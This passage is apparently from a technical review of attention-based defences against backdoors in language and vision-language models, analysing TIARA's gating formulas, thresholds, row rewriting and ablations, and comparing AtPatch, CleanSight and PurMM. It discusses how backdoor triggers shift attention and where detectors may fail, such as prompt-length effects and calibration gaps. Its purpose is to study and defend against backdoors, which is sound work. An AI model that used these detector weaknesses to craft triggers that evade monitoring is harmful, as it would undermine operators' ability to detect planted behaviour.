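The thresholds are $\tau_Z$ and $\tau_R$, and the $\eta$ values set how sharply the gate opens around them. Each sigmoid is close to 1 when its quantity is well below its threshold. The gate therefore stays nearly shut only if both quantities are low.

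Each quantity makes up for a weakness in the other. $Z$ can pick out one disturbed head in a layer where tail risk is generally low. But a backdoor that disturbs many heads also raises the layer's mean and standard deviation. When half the heads in a layer have a tail risk of 6 and the rest have 1, the disturbed heads are only one standard deviation above the mean, but the absolute threshold still catches them. This matters because Jin and colleagues found backdoors that made many heads attend to the prompt in similar ways.

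Most rows in a disturbed head may still be normal, so a row gate limits the intervention to the concentrated ones. The final strength multiplies the two gates by a maximum $\beta$:

$$g_{\text{row}} = S\big(\eta_C(C_i - \tau_C)\big), \qquad \lambda_i = \beta \, g_{\text{head}} \, g_{\text{row}}$$

The first version reports settings of 1.5 for both head thresholds, 0.5 for the row threshold, 6 for every $\eta$, and 8 for $\beta$. These settings give the following results for four invented cases.

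| Case | $R$ | $Z$ | Head gate | $C_i$ | Row gate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed head, concentrated row | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| Disturbed head, even row | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary head | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| Mild outlier in a calm layer | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 6.7 |

The last case is a concern because, if the tail risks of a layer's 32 heads follow a bell curve, the highest is usually about two standard deviations above the mean even when nothing is wrong. A relative threshold of 1.5 would therefore open the gate for at least one head in most layers on most clean prompts. But the first version reports that only 0.54% to 0.76% of heads activate on clean inputs, which is six to eight of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or about one for every four to six layers. Either Fan and colleagues count a head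 as activated only when its gate is well open and its rows are concentrated, or the code differs from the formula.

The first version also reports a peak $Z$ of 12.42 for a standard BadChain attack, which is impossible under the formula. No value in a group of 32 can lie more than √31 (about 5.6) standard deviations from the group's mean, and a $Z$ of 12.42 would need a group of at least 156 heads. The first version may have pooled heads from several layers. An operator who computes $Z$ within each layer, as the formula requires, will get smaller values and can't assume that 1.5 is the right threshold for them.

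The first version also tested TIGS without "dual gating" against BadChain. On GSM8K, removing the gating raised ASR from 10.5% to 15.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 78.2%. Less selective smoothing should lower accuracy. The rise in ASR is harder to explain, since smoothing extra rows shouldn't help a trigger, and it may depend on what replaced the gates.

### The score depends on prompt length

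The maximum score rises with the number of content positions, so it is higher for longer prompts. Within a prompt, it is lower for early rows, which have few positions to attend to. With natural logarithms, a row needs at least five content positions to reach 1.5. This limit matters little for a trigger near the start, because later rows can attend to it too.

The table again uses natural logarithms and shows two patterns at three lengths. In the first pattern, one position receives 90% of the content attention and the others share the rest equally. In the second, one position's raw attention score is five points higher than every other position's.

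| Content positions | Highest possible score | One position takes 90% | One position leads by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.82 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.89 | 0.51 |

If a head keeps 90% of its attention on one word, its concentration score grows with input length, although its behaviour hasn't changed. But a fixed lead in the raw scores yields less attention as the number of positions grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the raw scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of positions. A proof in *LM-Infinite* (2023) leads to a second upper limit on TIARA's score. If all raw scores lie between −*B* and *B*, entropy is at least log *n* − 2*B*, so the concentration score is at most 2*B* at any length.

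A longer prompt can therefore raise or lower scores, depending on whether the heads' raw scores become sharper to compensate. Thresholds set on short prompts may produce false positives or miss triggers on long ones. The first version's false positives rose sharply at 32,000 tokens.

One possible correction is to divide entropy by log *n*, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) does to compare attention across lengths. Subtracting that ratio from 1 would give a concentration score from 0 to 1, and the head with 90% of its attention on one word would score 0.69, 0.83 and 0.85 at the three lengths in the table. This would remove most of the growth, but the score for the trigger with a five-point lead would still fall to 0.07 at 1,000 positions. An operator would also have to test this change to TIARA and set new thresholds.

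The length limit also makes the published scores hard to explain. In the first version, the median peak row score was 8.52 for BadChain inputs that triggered the backdoor on GSM8K. With natural logarithms, a score that high requires at least 5,000 content positions. GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, so the prompts would have needed a very large amount of added text. With base 2, about 370 positions would be enough, which is plausible if the prompts included worked examples. Neither version states the base, but the derivations in both use steps that hold only for natural logarithms, and common software computes them by default.

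The clean figures look stranger in base 2. The first version's median peak on clean inputs was 2.14, which is the score of a row spread evenly over about one in every 8.5 content positions with natural logarithms, or one in every 4.4 with base 2. That peak comes from the most concentrated row in the whole prompt, yet healthy models normally have much more focused heads. The heads with almost zero entropy that Xu and colleagues found may all have been fixed on the first token, which TIARA's mask removes. But if even one was fixed on a content word, a clean prompt would score close to its maximum. The published scores may therefore include some scaling that the formulas leave out.

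A threshold copied from the paper could easily be wrong for an operator's own code. If the threshold was calculated with base-2 logarithms and the code uses natural ones, it will be 44% too high, apart from any effect of prompt length. It is safer to use natural logarithms throughout and set every threshold from scores that the same code produces on the operator's own prompts.

### Setting thresholds on clean prompts

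The first version used one set of thresholds for every model. In the revised version, Fan and colleagues tune them separately for each model family: Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (which reasons at length before it answers), and Qwen3-30B-A3B (which uses only some of its weights for each token).

Separate settings help because the reasoning model scores higher than Llama-3-8B on clean inputs. The median of each prompt's highest tail risk is 1.84 for the reasoning model and 1.52 for Llama. Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models concentrate attention on operators, constraints and other important tokens in a problem. A threshold just above Llama's usual range would often flag clean prompts on the reasoning model.

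They calibrate all three families on the same 500 clean prompts: 200 from GSM8K, 150 from UltraChat and 150 from HH-RLHF. They use 300 to develop the settings and 200 to check them. The search covers the number of layers to modify, the value of *k*, the gate strengths and the rebalancing strength. It also covers thresholds from the 0.90 to the 0.99 quantile, which leave between 10% and 1% of clean values above the threshold. They choose the settings by clean performance, selectivity and delay, then use them unchanged for all four attacks and all three tasks.

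A defence that did nothing would score perfectly on each of these criteria. They can't reward stopping attacks, because the operator has no triggered prompts to test. The limits on what the search may choose most likely keep the defence strong enough. The people who set those limits had already seen earlier versions of the method work against the same four attacks. The revised version's range for *k*, for example, is centred on the first version's value of 5. An operator can reuse the ranges for another model, but has no evidence from clean prompts that they will produce a strong enough defence. Testing the defence on a harmless planted backdoor of the kind described earlier would supply that evidence.

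Once the thresholds are fixed, TIARA needs no clean reference data, because it compares each prompt only with those thresholds and with other heads processing the same prompt. The calibration prompts should still resemble what users will send. Fan and colleagues calibrate on the same three English collections they use for testing, which favours their method. In the first version, they warn that code, text in several languages and prompts with retrieved documents may cause more false positives, partly because punctuation can carry much more meaning in such prompts.

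Triggered prompts in the calibration set could raise a threshold, but how much depends on which scores the quantile is computed from. If it is computed from each prompt's highest score, four triggered prompts out of 300 are enough to raise the 0.99 quantile to the level of a successful attack. If it is computed from all rows, the same four prompts would make little difference, because each has only a few disturbed rows among hundreds of thousands. Setting thresholds over rows or heads is therefore safer when some calibration prompts may contain triggers.

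### How much clean prompts change

The first version measured selectivity by counting attention rows with a strength above zero on clean prompts. It reports 0.51% for GSM8K, 0.58% for HH-RLHF and 0.64% for UltraChat. But strength is computed with a sigmoid, which never reaches zero. With the published settings, every row that has content gets a strength of at least about 0.00005, so a literal count would give 100%. Low-precision rounding may turn some of the smallest strengths into exact zeros, but it is unlikely to do so for more than 99% of rows. The count must have used a cutoff that the first version doesn't state, and another team can't reproduce the percentages without it.

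If 0.51% of rows are modified, a 512-token prompt on Llama-3-8B would have about 2,700 modified rows. Many clean prompts would also get more than slight smoothing. In the first version, the median for the highest tail risk in a clean GSM8K prompt was 1.48, just below the threshold of 1.5. By the published formula, a head at that level has a gate of at least 0.47 whatever its relative score, and its most concentrated row gets a strength of at least 3.7 out of 8. At least half of those prompts would therefore have one or more rows smoothed at that strength or higher.

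The revised version measures how much TIARA actually changes attention on each clean prompt. This is a better measure because it accounts for the size of the intervention, so thousands of negligible strengths no longer matter. The median change is between 0.018 and 0.024, and 3.3% to 7.1% of prompts have a change above 0.05. At those rates, a service that handles 100,000 clean prompts a day would have 3,300 to 7,100 above 0.05. That is far too many for staff to investigate as possible attacks, but an operator can sample them and compare the answers with and without the defence.

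## Rewriting the flagged attention rows

The gates give each attention row a strength λ, which is close to zero for ordinary rows and approaches 8 for concentrated rows in disturbed heads, with the first version's settings. TIARA uses λ to correct the row in two ways. Power smoothing evens out attention among the content positions, and mass reallocation moves attention from structural positions to content positions. TIARA then rebuilds the row so that its weights still sum to one, and the head uses the new weights to sum the values. The trigger often ends up with more attention, not less as one would expect, which makes it hard to say why the defence works.

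### Smoothing the content positions

Smoothing starts from the content shares $p_{i,j}$, the weights of the content positions rescaled to sum to one. TIARA raises each share to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales again:

$$\omega_c = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma_c \lambda_i}, \qquad q_{i,j} = \frac{p_{i,j}^{\,\omega_c}}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{C}_i} p_{i,u}^{\,\omega_c}}$$

The fixed gain $\gamma_c$ sets how fast the exponent falls as the strength rises. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and an exponent of 0 would give every content position the same share. The strength has a maximum, so the exponent never reaches 0.

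Each share is proportional to $e^s$, where *s* is the raw attention score. Raising the shares to the power $\omega_c$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the raw scores by $\omega_c$ before the softmax. Code can multiply the scores instead, which avoids taking powers of very small numbers.

Smoothing keeps the order of the content positions, because the larger of two positive numbers is still the larger after both are raised to the same positive power. It only narrows the gaps:

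$$\log \frac{q_{i,u}}{q_{i,v}} = \omega_c \log \frac{p_{i,u}}{p_{i,v}}$$

An exponent of 1/2 reduces a 21-to-1 ratio of attention between two positions to about 4.6 to 1. If the trigger had the most attention of any content position before smoothing, it still has the most afterwards. TIARA doesn't have to locate the trigger and never removes it.

The entropy of the content shares rises with the strength. To see this, drop the subscripts, write $s_j = \log p_j$ and let *Z* be the sum in the denominator, so that $\log q_j = \omega s_j - \log Z$. The entropy is then

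$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j = \log Z - \omega M, \qquad M = \sum_j q_j s_j$$

As $\omega$ changes, $\log Z$ changes at the rate *M*, and $\omega M$ changes at the rate $M + \omega \frac{dM}{d\omega}$. The two *M*s cancel. The remaining derivative, $\frac{dM}{d\omega} = \sum_j q_j (s_j - M)\, s_j$, is the variance *V* of the log shares, which can't be negative. The exponent itself falls with strength at the rate $\gamma_c \omega^2$, so:

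$$\frac{dH}{d\omega} = -\omega V \le 0, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\lambda} = \gamma_c\, \omega^3\, V \ge 0$$

Smoothing leaves the entropy unchanged only when all the content shares are already equal. The concentration score is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so smoothing always lowers the score when the shares are uneven. The proof covers only the content shares, and the whole row can become more uneven when TIARA adds attention to a content block that already held most of the row's attention.

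### Moving attention between the two groups

Smoothing leaves the content mass $m_i$ as it was. The other correction raises it by shrinking the weight of every structural position by the same factor, with its own gain $\gamma_r$:

$$\omega_r = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma_r \lambda_i}, \qquad \rho_i = 1 - \omega_r (1 - m_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the new content mass. It is higher than $m_i$ whenever the strength is above zero and the row has any attention on structural positions. Attention moves only from structural positions to content positions.

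Fan and colleagues use two gains so that the corrections to the shares and the mass can grow at different speeds. They have not published the values. In the first version, they report only that $\gamma_r$ was the larger gain and that results changed little as long as this held. An operator who writes their own code therefore has to search for both values.

### Rebuilding a valid row

The rebuilt row combines the new shares with the new content mass:

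$$\hat{a}_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \rho_i\, q_{i,j} & \text{for content positions} \\ \omega_r\, a_{i,j} & \text{for structural positions} \end{cases}$$

No weight is negative. The content weights sum to $\rho_i$ and the structural weights to $\omega_r(1-m_i)$, which is $1-\rho_i$, so the row sums to one. At zero strength both factors equal 1, so the shares stay at $p_{i,j}$, the content mass stays at $m_i$, and the formula returns the original row exactly. The gates never shut completely, so a correction that changed rows at zero strength would disturb every row in the model.

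The rebuilt row is also the smallest change that meets the two targets, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new row *z* and an old row *a*, the divergence is

$$D(z \,\|\, a) = \sum_j z_j \log \frac{z_j}{a_j}$$

It is zero when the rows *z* and *a* are identical, and it grows as *z* puts more weight on positions that had little in *a*. The targets require the content positions to hold a total weight of $\rho$, divided among them in the shares *q*.

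These targets already fix every content weight at $\rho q_j$. The only open choice is how to divide the remaining $1-\rho$ among the structural positions. Let $b_j$ be the shares in which they divided their attention before, and $r_j$ the shares in which they will divide it now. The structural part of the divergence is then

$$(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-m} + (1-\rho)\, D(r \,\|\, b)$$

The left-hand term is the same for every choice. $D(r\,\|\,b)$ is never negative and is zero only when $r = b$. The smallest change therefore keeps the old proportions and multiplies every structural weight by $(1-\rho)/(1-m)$, which equals $\omega_r$.

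The guarantee is modest. If a row's only structural position is the start marker, any method that met the targets would produce the same row. The proof also doesn't show that these are the right targets.

The first version similarly justifies the smoothed shares as those that minimise $D(q \,\|\, p) - \gamma_c\lambda H(q)$, which balances staying close to the original shares against having high entropy. This expands to $(1+\gamma_c\lambda)\sum q_j \log q_j - \sum q_j \log p_j$, and dividing by $1+\gamma_c\lambda$ gives $\sum q_j \log (q_j / p_j^{\,\omega_c})$. Apart from a constant, that is the divergence between $q$ and the rescaled powers, so it is smallest when the two are equal. A higher strength gives more weight to evenness.

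### Two rows worked through

In the row for "numbers" from the earlier example, "Add these mnemonics numbers", the trigger "mnemonics" has a content share of 0.90 and the other words have 0.043, 0.029 and 0.029. The real gains are unknown, so for illustration we assume gains of 0.125 and 0.25 at a strength of 8, which give a smoothing exponent of 1/2 and a structural factor of 1/3, respectively.

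The square roots of the four shares are 0.949, 0.207, 0.169 and 0.169, which sum to 1.494. Dividing each root by this sum gives new shares of 0.635, 0.139, 0.113 and 0.113, which lowers the concentration score from 0.95 to 0.33. The final weights depend on how much of the row's attention the start marker had, so the table shows a light sink with 0.30 and a heavy sink with 0.80.

| Position | Light sink, before | Light sink, after | Heavy sink, before | Heavy sink, after |
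|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.267 |
| Add | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.083 |
| these | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.083 |
| mnemonics (trigger) | 0.630 | 0.572 | 0.180 | 0.466 |
| numbers | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.102 |

With the light sink, the trigger's attention weight falls from 0.63 to about 0.57. With the heavy sink, it rises from 0.18 to about 0.47, and the trigger replaces the start marker as the most attended position in the row. At these settings, the trigger gains attention whenever the structural positions initially hold more than about 0.38 of the row's attention.

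Heavy sinks are common. Barbero and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the main test model, about 46% of heads gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. In the 405-billion-parameter version, 78% of heads did. Those figures come from ordinary prompts, though, and a head that a trigger has captured may look more like the light-sink row, in which case the total attention on the trigger would fall slightly.

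Two papers give reason to expect that of at least some heads. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker's value vector is the smallest in that head, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens.

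*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that this arrangement is necessary for a simple task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a marked position (the trigger) and zero everywhere else. A single-layer model can do this with vanishing error only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start marker at every unmarked position. When the experimenters replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one, the sinks disappeared and accuracy held up. A backdoor similarly has to do nothing until its trigger appears, so a backdoor head may well keep its attention on the start marker and shift it only to the trigger.

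Resting heads are also where a false alarm could do the most harm. As noted earlier, a harmless row with 0.98 on the start marker and the rest on one word scores as highly concentrated, so the row gate opens. If the head gate opens too, smoothing does almost nothing, because one word already has the whole content share. Reallocation, however, raises that word from 0.02 to about 0.67, which switches on a head that had been off. At the same gains, an ordinary head with a strength of 0.007, as in the earlier table of cases, would lose only about 0.2% of its structural attention.

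The defence changes attention much more for successful attacks than for clean prompts, as it should. Fan and colleagues measured typical changes of 0.241 and 0.018 respectively, a ratio of about 13.

### What each correction contributes

Fan and colleagues tested the corrections separately on Llama-3-8B. The ASR in the table is the macro average, and clean accuracy is for GSM8K. Next to their results, the table shows the trigger's final weight in the two invented rows, calculated with the same exponent and factor as before.

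| Correction | Trigger, light sink (from 0.63) | Trigger, heavy sink (from 0.18) | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 0.44 | 0.13 | 16.5% | 81.0% |
| Mass reallocation only | 0.81 | 0.66 | 11.3% | 76.8% |
| Naive write-back | | | 10.1% | 73.2% |
| Full TIARA | 0.57 | 0.47 | 10.6% | 80.5% |

Smoothing alone always reduces attention to a dominant trigger, and it is the least effective of the four. Mass reallocation alone always increases attention to the trigger, because it multiplies every content weight in the row by $\rho/m$, but it still cuts ASR from 97.8% to 11.3%. Reduced attention to the trigger in the rewritten rows therefore can't be what stops most of the attacks.

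The first version offers a reason why smoothing alone is weaker. When the content mass $m$ doesn't change, the divergence between the new row and the old one is $m \cdot D(q \,\|\, p)$. In the example, $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.25, so smoothing changes the light-sink row by 0.18 and the heavy-sink row by only 0.05. This explains why smoothing has little effect on heavy-sink rows, where the content block is small, but not why adding attention to the trigger is useful.

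Smoothing mainly makes reallocation less harmful to clean accuracy. Adding it to reallocation raises clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowers ASR by 0.7 points. Clean accuracy probably improves because reallocation alone amplifies whatever a harmless row was focused on, and smoothing limits this. In the heavy-sink row, reallocation alone raises one word's weight from 0.18 to 0.66. With smoothing as well, the weight rises to only 0.47, and the difference goes to the other words. Adding reallocation to smoothing lowers ASR by 5.9 points and clean accuracy by half a point, or about seven of 1,319 problems.

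The naive write-back puts the smoothed weights into the row without the constrained reconstruction. It reaches nearly the same ASR as full TIARA but loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy. In the first version, which tested this only on BadChain, accuracy fell 7.3 points on GSM8K, and quality scores fell 8.1 points on UltraChat and 7.8 on HH-RLHF.

The first version attributes the fault to an imbalance between corrected content positions and untouched structural ones. One natural mistake would cause this imbalance. Suppose the code replaces the content weights with the shares *q*, which sum to one, leaves the start marker at 0.80, and divides everything by the total of 1.80. Even at zero strength, the content mass would rise from 0.20 to 0.56 and the trigger's weight from 0.18 to 0.50. Every row with a heavy sink would change, flagged or not. An operator can easily catch this error by setting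 the strength to zero and checking that the outputs match the undefended model's to within rounding.

Some of the harm from reallocation may come from taking attention away from the start marker. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, used a similar transfer to make models more accurate, with no backdoor involved. They looked for sinks, tokens that received more than five times the average attention. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the start marker made up 48% of these, full stops 29% and line breaks 19%. They reduced the attention on sinks in the later part of the text, shared the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to what each already had, and left the start marker alone. When they treated one head at a time, accuracy on a broad knowledge test improved in more than three quarters of cases, and the largest drop was 0.39%. Their final method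 treats only heads that improved accuracy on held-out examples.

TIARA shrinks the attention on the start marker as well as on punctuation. A version that shrank only the attention on punctuation might damage clean answers less, but there is no evidence that it would still stop attacks.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

A simpler way to flatten attention is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score in a row by the same number before the softmax. Dividing by 2 has the same effect as raising all the weights to the power 1/2 and rescaling them, with the start marker included. Fan and colleagues compared it with TIARA under BadChain, at equal clean accuracy:

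| Method | ASR under BadChain |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on every row | 37.8% |
| Temperature scaling gated by risk | 19.3% |
| TIARA | 10.5% |

Ungated scaling changes every row of every prompt, so it has to stay mild to keep clean answers intact. Gating by risk removes that constraint and accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Operators who want a simpler method could get much of the benefit by gating ordinary temperature scaling by risk.

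The last 8.8 points come from how the flagged rows change. In the two invented rows, a temperature of 2 leaves the trigger with 0.44 and 0.27, less than TIARA does. Both methods take square roots, so the proportions among the content words are the same. The only difference is in the start marker, which keeps 0.30 in the light-sink row and 0.57 in the heavy-sink row under temperature scaling, against 0.10 and 0.27 under TIARA. This again suggests that the structural mass explains the gap, although the test held clean accuracy equal and not the exponent, so the gated version may have used a weaker exponent.

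### Why it works

Mass reallocation by itself is the most puzzling case, and its effect on a head's output is easy to write down:

$$\hat{o}_i = \frac{\rho_i}{m_i}\,(\text{content part of } o_i) + \omega_r\,(\text{structural part of } o_i)$$

If the start marker is the only structural position that matters and its value is close to zero, the output keeps its direction but grows by a factor of 1.3 in the light-sink row and 3.7 in the heavy-sink row. It is not obvious why a backdoor would fail when the head that attends to its trigger contributes more strongly. There are at least three possible explanations, all untested.

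Punctuation might carry part of the trigger's influence. A full stop after the trigger can attend to it in one layer, and later positions can then get that information from the full stop. Shrinking the structural weights would weaken this route. The start marker can't pass on the trigger's information because it attends only to itself.

Punctuation carries information in some models. *SepLLM* (2024) suggests that separators such as commas and full stops hold a compressed version of the text before them. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered accuracy, though text without them is also harder to read.

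*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly. The researchers trained three models to answer simple logic questions, then zeroed either the internal vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layers in Gemma. If TIARA depended on this route, it should work much better on some model families than on others. Its macro ASR ranges only from 9.8% to 14.1% across three families, but nobody has measured how much each family relies on punctuation.

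There is also evidence that trigger information can stay on the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues traced the Latin triggers in the Gaperon models and found that the information gathered at the trigger's last token, a content position, within the early layers. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information first appeared at an intermediate token and moved to the last trigger token around layer 12.

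Another possibility is that the enlarged outputs push the model's internal vectors outside the range in which the planted behaviour works. The later layers would then fail to respond to a signal that is still present and stronger than before. If so, the defence may be damaging the answers to triggered prompts rather than restoring them. Clean accuracy wouldn't show this damage because TIARA changes clean prompts far less, and ASR wouldn't because a garbled answer counts as a failed attack. An operator with a planted backdoor can check by scoring the defended model's answers to triggered mathematics problems against the correct ones.

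The third explanation is that the trigger loses attention in later layers. Rewriting a row in layer 5 might give the trigger more weight there but also change the vectors passed to later layers, so that the heads in layer 12 no longer attend strongly to it. Recording the trigger's attention in every layer, with and without the defence, would show whether this happens.

The behaviour of sinks in healthy models is an uncertain guide here. When Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a prompt with a near synonym, the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start marker than with it. Moving attention away from the sink could therefore blend the trigger with the words around it until it is hard to recognise, or it could spread the trigger's influence to more positions.

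In the equal-budget test described earlier, rewriting high-risk rows stopped far more attacks than rewriting low-risk ones. Low-risk rows already spread their content attention fairly evenly, so smoothing changes them little. If Fan and colleagues applied the same two corrections to these rows, most of the budget must have gone into reallocation. Reallocation would then stop attacks only in rows whose content attention is concentrated.

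However, the budget measures changes in attention weights, and equal changes in weights can change a head's output by different amounts. Moving 0.3 of a row's attention from the start marker to one word with a large value vector changes the output much more than spreading it over a hundred words whose values partly cancel. Concentrated rows are more likely to resemble the first case, so the gap between high-risk and low-risk rows may partly reflect larger output changes per unit of budget. A stricter control would change the heads' outputs by equal amounts.

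An operator could distinguish between several of these explanations by running mass reallocation twice against a planted backdoor, shrinking only the attention on the start marker in one run and only the attention on punctuation in the other. If shrinking the attention on punctuation stops the attack, the trigger's influence probably travels through the punctuation. If shrinking the attention on the start marker is enough, the punctuation matters little, and the larger outputs or their effects on later layers are more likely explanations.

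## Other methods that redistribute attention, and the data they need

TIARA redistributes attention based on how concentrated an attention row is, without locating the trigger. Several other methods try to locate the trigger, or the heads that respond to it, and then cut the attention there. To identify abnormal attention, they need reconstructed triggers, clean examples, known attacks or other parts of the same input, depending on the method. Their developers tested them on different models and attacks, so a lower ASR for one method doesn't show that it is the better defence.

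### Replacing a suspicious column

The attention rows of one head stack to form a grid. Each column holds the weights that all positions give to one position, so a trigger that attracts attention from everywhere appears as a column of high weights. AtPatch, a defence by Weng and colleagues, looks for such columns and overwrites them.

AtPatch learns to recognise these columns from examples, which the operator has to produce without knowing the trigger. For every class *c* that an attacker might target, Weng and colleagues search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

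$$\min_{M,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(c, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot \Delta$$

The mask *M* marks the pixels to change, $\Delta$ holds their new contents, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model *f* predicts *c*. The last term penalises large patches. If the model has a backdoor for class *c*, a small patch should be enough to produce that prediction, and it can replace the real trigger. Weng and colleagues pair each clean image with a patched copy, label the columns under the patch as anomalous, and train a small neural network detector on the resulting grids. The whole preparation takes under two minutes on average.

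At test time, the detector gives each column a probability of being anomalous. AtPatch replaces any column above 0.1 with the average column for the same position in clean inputs, and rescales the rest of each row. If position *k* is flagged and its average clean weight is $b_{i,k}$, the new row is:

$$\hat a_{i,k} = b_{i,k}, \qquad \hat a_{i,j} = a_{i,j}\,\frac{1-b_{i,k}}{1-a_{i,k}} \quad (j \ne k)$$

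In the earlier example with "paint" and "door", the trigger word received 0.934 of the row's attention and the start marker received 0.047. Suppose the average clean weight at the trigger's position is 0.087, the weight "paint" received. AtPatch sets the trigger's weight to 0.087 and multiplies the other weights by about 14, which restores exactly the row that "paint" produced. The head's output falls from 9.41 to 1.85, but stays above the clean output of 1.15 because the trigger keeps its large value vector.

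The rescaling matters as much as the replacement. Without it, the trigger in this row would have an attention weight of 0.087, still more than the combined 0.066 of all the other positions. When Weng and colleagues left out the rescaling in one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ASR was 22.4% instead of 0.6%.

Weng and colleagues tested AtPatch on three vision transformers, each with three attacks. Average ASR fell from 98.8% to 0.5%, and average accuracy on clean images went from 88.9% to 88.8%. In the three image tests for which they report false alarms, the detector wrongly flagged at least one column in 2% to 8% of clean grids. These errors reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because replacing a healthy column with an average clean one is a small change.

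Most of this would be hard to repeat on a model that writes text. The search can try each of a digit classifier's ten possible targets in turn, but a generative model could have been trained to produce any text. The search also adjusts pixels in small steps, which isn't possible with words. And the average column for position 37 is meaningful for images because the model cuts them all into the same grid, but the word at position 37 changes from prompt to prompt.

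Weng and colleagues ran one test on text, using a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. ASR fell from 97.9% to 0.7%, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.3%. They don't explain how they adapted the trigger search to words. The test also avoids the problem of unlimited targets, because the model has only two labels.

### Comparing each input with clean ones

CleanSight, the defence of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't reconstruct any triggers. It protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and it relies on the shift of attention from text to image described earlier. For each head *h* in a few middle layers, CleanSight takes the row of the token the model is currently processing for its answer and divides the attention on the image by the attention on the user's text. It then measures how far these ratios $r_h$ are from their usual values:

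$$d = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{r_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2}$$

The means $\mu_h$ and standard deviations $\sigma_h$ come from 200 clean image-question pairs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main test model, Zhang and colleagues use layers 10 to 12, where information from the image starts to influence the text. With 32 heads per layer, that gives 96 ratios. CleanSight flags an input when its *d* exceeds the 99th percentile of *d* on the clean pairs.

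For a flagged input, CleanSight finds every image token that gets more than 0.0001 of at least one head's attention in the last of these layers. It adds a large negative number to these tokens' raw scores in all later layers and throughout decoding, so the softmax shifts almost all of their attention to the other positions. This correction is cruder than AtPatch's because it doesn't restore a normal share of attention to the suspicious tokens.

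CleanSight may also be less selective than it seems, hiding much of the image from the later layers. LLaVA-1.5 splits an image into 576 tokens. If a head spread just a tenth of its attention evenly over them, each would get 0.00017 and exceed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues suspect that removing clean tokens does little harm at this stage because the model has already absorbed their content in earlier layers.

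CleanSight was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B against six attacks, using two image question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. ASR was 92% to 100% without a defence and at most 4.7% with CleanSight. The highest values with CleanSight came from TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer and so shifts attention less. CleanSight also reduced ASR to zero on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL, and four Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each tested with three of the attacks.

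Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B as almost unchanged, which is true of most of their tests. With the VLOOD attack, however, the clean score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on one set of questions and rose from 53.7 to 65.0 on the other. A defence has no obvious way to improve clean answers by 11 points, so these scores are probably noisy, and small differences between methods mean little.

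The clean examples let CleanSight leave most clean inputs alone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detection step and pruned every input, clean scores dropped by 9 to 14 points. With 200 examples, the detector flagged 2% to 5% of clean inputs in tests with three common attacks, somewhat more than the 1% expected from a threshold at the 99th percentile. Only two of the 200 examples lie above that threshold, so its position is uncertain. With about ten examples, the detector still caught nearly all attacks, but it flagged just under 20% of clean inputs.

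The ratio has no direct equivalent in a text-only model. An image trigger and the user's question occupy separate blocks of tokens, so attention can visibly move from one to the other. A text trigger is usually part of the same prompt as the request, and the operator doesn't know which words make up the trigger.

### Using nothing but the current image

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) needs no clean examples because it compares the tokens of an image with one another. In each layer, it averages attention over all heads and calculates how much each image token gets from the positions that can attend to it. It then groups the tokens by this amount using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treats the group with the highest average as suspect in that layer.

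Collecting the suspect tokens from all layers gives too many. Jiang and colleagues observed that in backdoored models, early layers look normal even when a trigger is present, while deeper layers focus on it. PurMM therefore keeps all suspect tokens from the deeper half of the layers, and keeps one from an earlier layer only if it lies within a 3×3 square of tokens around a suspect token from the deeper half.

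PurMM uses attention only to find the trigger and doesn't rewrite any attention rows. It sets the embeddings of the suspected tokens to zero and runs the model again from the start. This changes attention indirectly, by removing the trigger from the input.

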